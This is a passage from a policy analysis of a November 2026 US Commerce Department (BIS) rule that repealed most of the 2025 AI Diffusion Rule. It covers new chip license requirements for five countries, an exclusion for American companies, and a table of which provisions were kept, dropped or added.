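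BIS goes further in places, making what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deals with Chinese customers. Anyone who relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice will want to contest them. Operators may comply anyway, because a data center that cannot get new chips falls behind within a year or two, though those that already have all the chips they need have less reason to.

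### Five countries and an exclusion for American companies

The second new control requires exporters to get a license before shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The 2023 requirements apply again to countries that were already on the list, including the Gulf states. All other countries, including Poland and India, are again subject to the rules that applied to them at the end of 2024.

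BIS also warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, downgrade those countries in the export control system, or put the people and companies involved on the Entity List.

For Malaysian buyers, the result is stricter in one way than the 2025 rule, which the administration had called an insult to partners. The low-volume exception ended with the rest of that rule, so a Malaysian university that could have bought 1,699 H100s a year by signing a certificate may now need a license to buy one. There is also no published ceiling, so Malaysia can import more than 50,000 licensed chips if BIS agrees, but it has no figure to plan around.

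American companies do not need the license. The exclusion covers any number of chips for a company headquartered in the United States or owned by one, as long as the exporter files monthly reports. Oracle, whose $6.5 billion plan for Malaysia would probably have taken it over the 7 percent limit, can now put all its foreign chips there. It would still need a license to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, since the control on data centers applies to American owners too.

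There is a security case for the exclusion. American prosecutors can easily pursue an American parent company, which also has more to lose than a local firm with one building. Both points also apply, less strongly, to a large Japanese or French company. Japan and France were in the first tier in January 2025, and their cloud companies could have applied for universal validated status on much the same terms as American ones. In Malaysia, those companies now need licenses that their American competitors do not.

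### What BIS kept

BIS deleted most of the 2025 rule. Gayed (2026), writing for investors in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists the deleted provisions: the exception for companies in partner countries, the low-volume exception, the framework for validated data centers, the worldwide license requirement, and every part of the control on model weights. Those parts included ECCN 4E091, the claim of jurisdiction over models trained abroad on American chips, and the definition of "model weights".

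Two parts of the rule survived. One is the exception for manufacturers of chips and servers. According to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025), companies with a parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country cannot use it. Licenses are now required for Malaysia and Thailand, so server factories there need the exception more than they did when BIS created it.

The other provision still in effect, the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, is less visible but more important. Under the narrower 2023 version, American export law did not cover a chip shipped from Taiwan to a German-owned data center in Frankfurt.

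The new control applies to data centers wherever they are, because a Chinese company that lost its cluster in Johor could otherwise have rented one in Frankfurt. The control could hardly work on the old jurisdictional basis, so the administration adopted the 2025 rule's broadest claim of jurisdiction, even though it had called that rule ill-conceived.

The November rule also tightens the controls on making chips. A foundry such as TSMC must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-center chip, whatever its customer says, unless the designer is approved or the foundry can overcome the presumption in another permitted way. BIS has now removed some of those other options for designers in countries that need a license for AI chips. CSIS predicted in 2025 that countries under a ceiling would start to design their own chips, but a Brazilian or Malaysian company that tried this today would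 find it harder to have them made.

### First reactions

BIS again used an interim final rule, and the 132-page replacement took effect without prior notice or comment. Nvidia had complained in January 2025 that the Biden administration drafted the Diffusion Rule, which ran to more than 200 pages, in secret.

Lawyers for the affected companies were the first to respond in detail, and Morrison Foerster and Wiley both treated the rule as more than a simple repeal. Morrison Foerster said that some parts of the rule were generally expected and others were not, and that it would have major implications for many industries. Wiley judged that BIS had considerably narrowed its old position on cloud computing but had not completely overturned it.

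Gayed calls the rule's replacement one of the largest deregulatory reversals in technology policy, and welcomes it for favoring American companies over foreign ones in five fast-growing markets. The new rules do favor American companies. But "deregulatory" describes their effect on Poland and Oracle better than their effect on Malaysia, where no license requirement was in force before and one now covers nearly everyone except Americans.

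Of the five countries, Singapore was in the most delicate position, because Megaspeed, the company at the center of the affair, was based there. Singapore confirmed the week before the rule that it had investigated the company, which was too late to keep it off the list. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain by the affair, which concerned Southeast Asia.

Trump left for Asia on the day BIS released the rule, expecting to meet President Xi for the third time that year. Members of Congress were already pressing for further measures, including powers to review chip licenses for China and a system for tracking chips after sale. BIS can withdraw the rule as easily as it issued it, so lawmakers who do not trust the administration on China still have a reason to write the controls into law.

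### The 2025 provisions after the repeal

The table sets out what happened to the main provisions and which framing fits each of them best.

| Provision | Outcome in November 2026 | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ceilings for countries and for validated companies | Dropped | Structural |
| Limits on where American cloud companies place their chips | Dropped | Structural |
| Limit on where companies train the largest closed models | Dropped | Structural |
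| License requirement and security standards for closed weights | Dropped | Misuse |
| Ban on using chips for censorship or unlawful surveillance | Dropped | Misuse |
| License requirement for Chinese companies everywhere, from 2023 | Kept | Misuse |
| American jurisdiction over foreign-made chips worldwide | Kept | Any |
| Exception for manufacturers | Kept | None |
| License for data centers that serve Chinese companies | Added | Misuse |
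| License for chips bound for five countries | Added | Misuse |
| Exclusion for American companies in those countries | Added | None (export promotion) |
| Fewer ways for some designers to have chips made | Added | Misuse |

All the provisions that limited what a friendly country could achieve with its own chips are gone. Malaysia needs licenses because chips sent there might be diverted elsewhere, and BIS shows no concern about how powerful Malaysia might become. If BIS had been worried about that, it would also have counted American-owned chips in Malaysia, as the 2025 rule did through its percentage limits.

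The control on renting is the most telling item, because BIS wrote it anew under an administration that says it wants to sell more American computing power. The control costs American companies money, because a Malaysian data center that cannot rent a cluster to ByteDance does not need to buy Nvidia chips for it. The reasons BIS gave for accepting that loss are similar to those behind the 2025 rule: better weapons (including weapons of mass destruction), cyberattacks and espionage. BIS's examples do not include domestic surveillance, which was on the January 2025 list, and they do not mention terrorists or amateurs.

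The control is so broad that its purpose may not be only to prevent misuse. A Chinese bank that wants 1,000 H100s in Singapore to answer customers' questions poses no obvious military threat, but its data center still needs a license. BIS could reply that nobody in Singapore can tell a bank's work from an army's, and that case-by-case review allows it to approve the bank. Morrison Foerster sees the controls since 2022 as a long effort to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies for both military and civilian purposes. On that view, the control is part of a competition for power, and the list of weapons is the part of the case that is easiest to state in a regulation. The exemption for recommender systems counts somewhat against this view, since it lets some of China's richest technology companies keep using American chips for a very profitable purpose. If BIS ever publishes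 its licensing decisions, I would expect them to settle the question. Approvals for banks and refusals for military suppliers would suggest that the aim is to prevent misuse, whereas refusals for everyone would suggest rivalry.

The deletion of the weights control is hard to reconcile with the view that a framing dictates the policy. The control fitted the fear of misuse at least as well as the control on renting does, and the same department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 had shown how much it feared foreign use of an American model. Five months later it deleted the only standing export control on models and put nothing in its place. A published rule, with a threshold and a deadline, now restricts a foreign intelligence service's use of an American company's chips, but the only obstacles to its getting a copy of the model are the developer's own security and the possibility of another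 letter.
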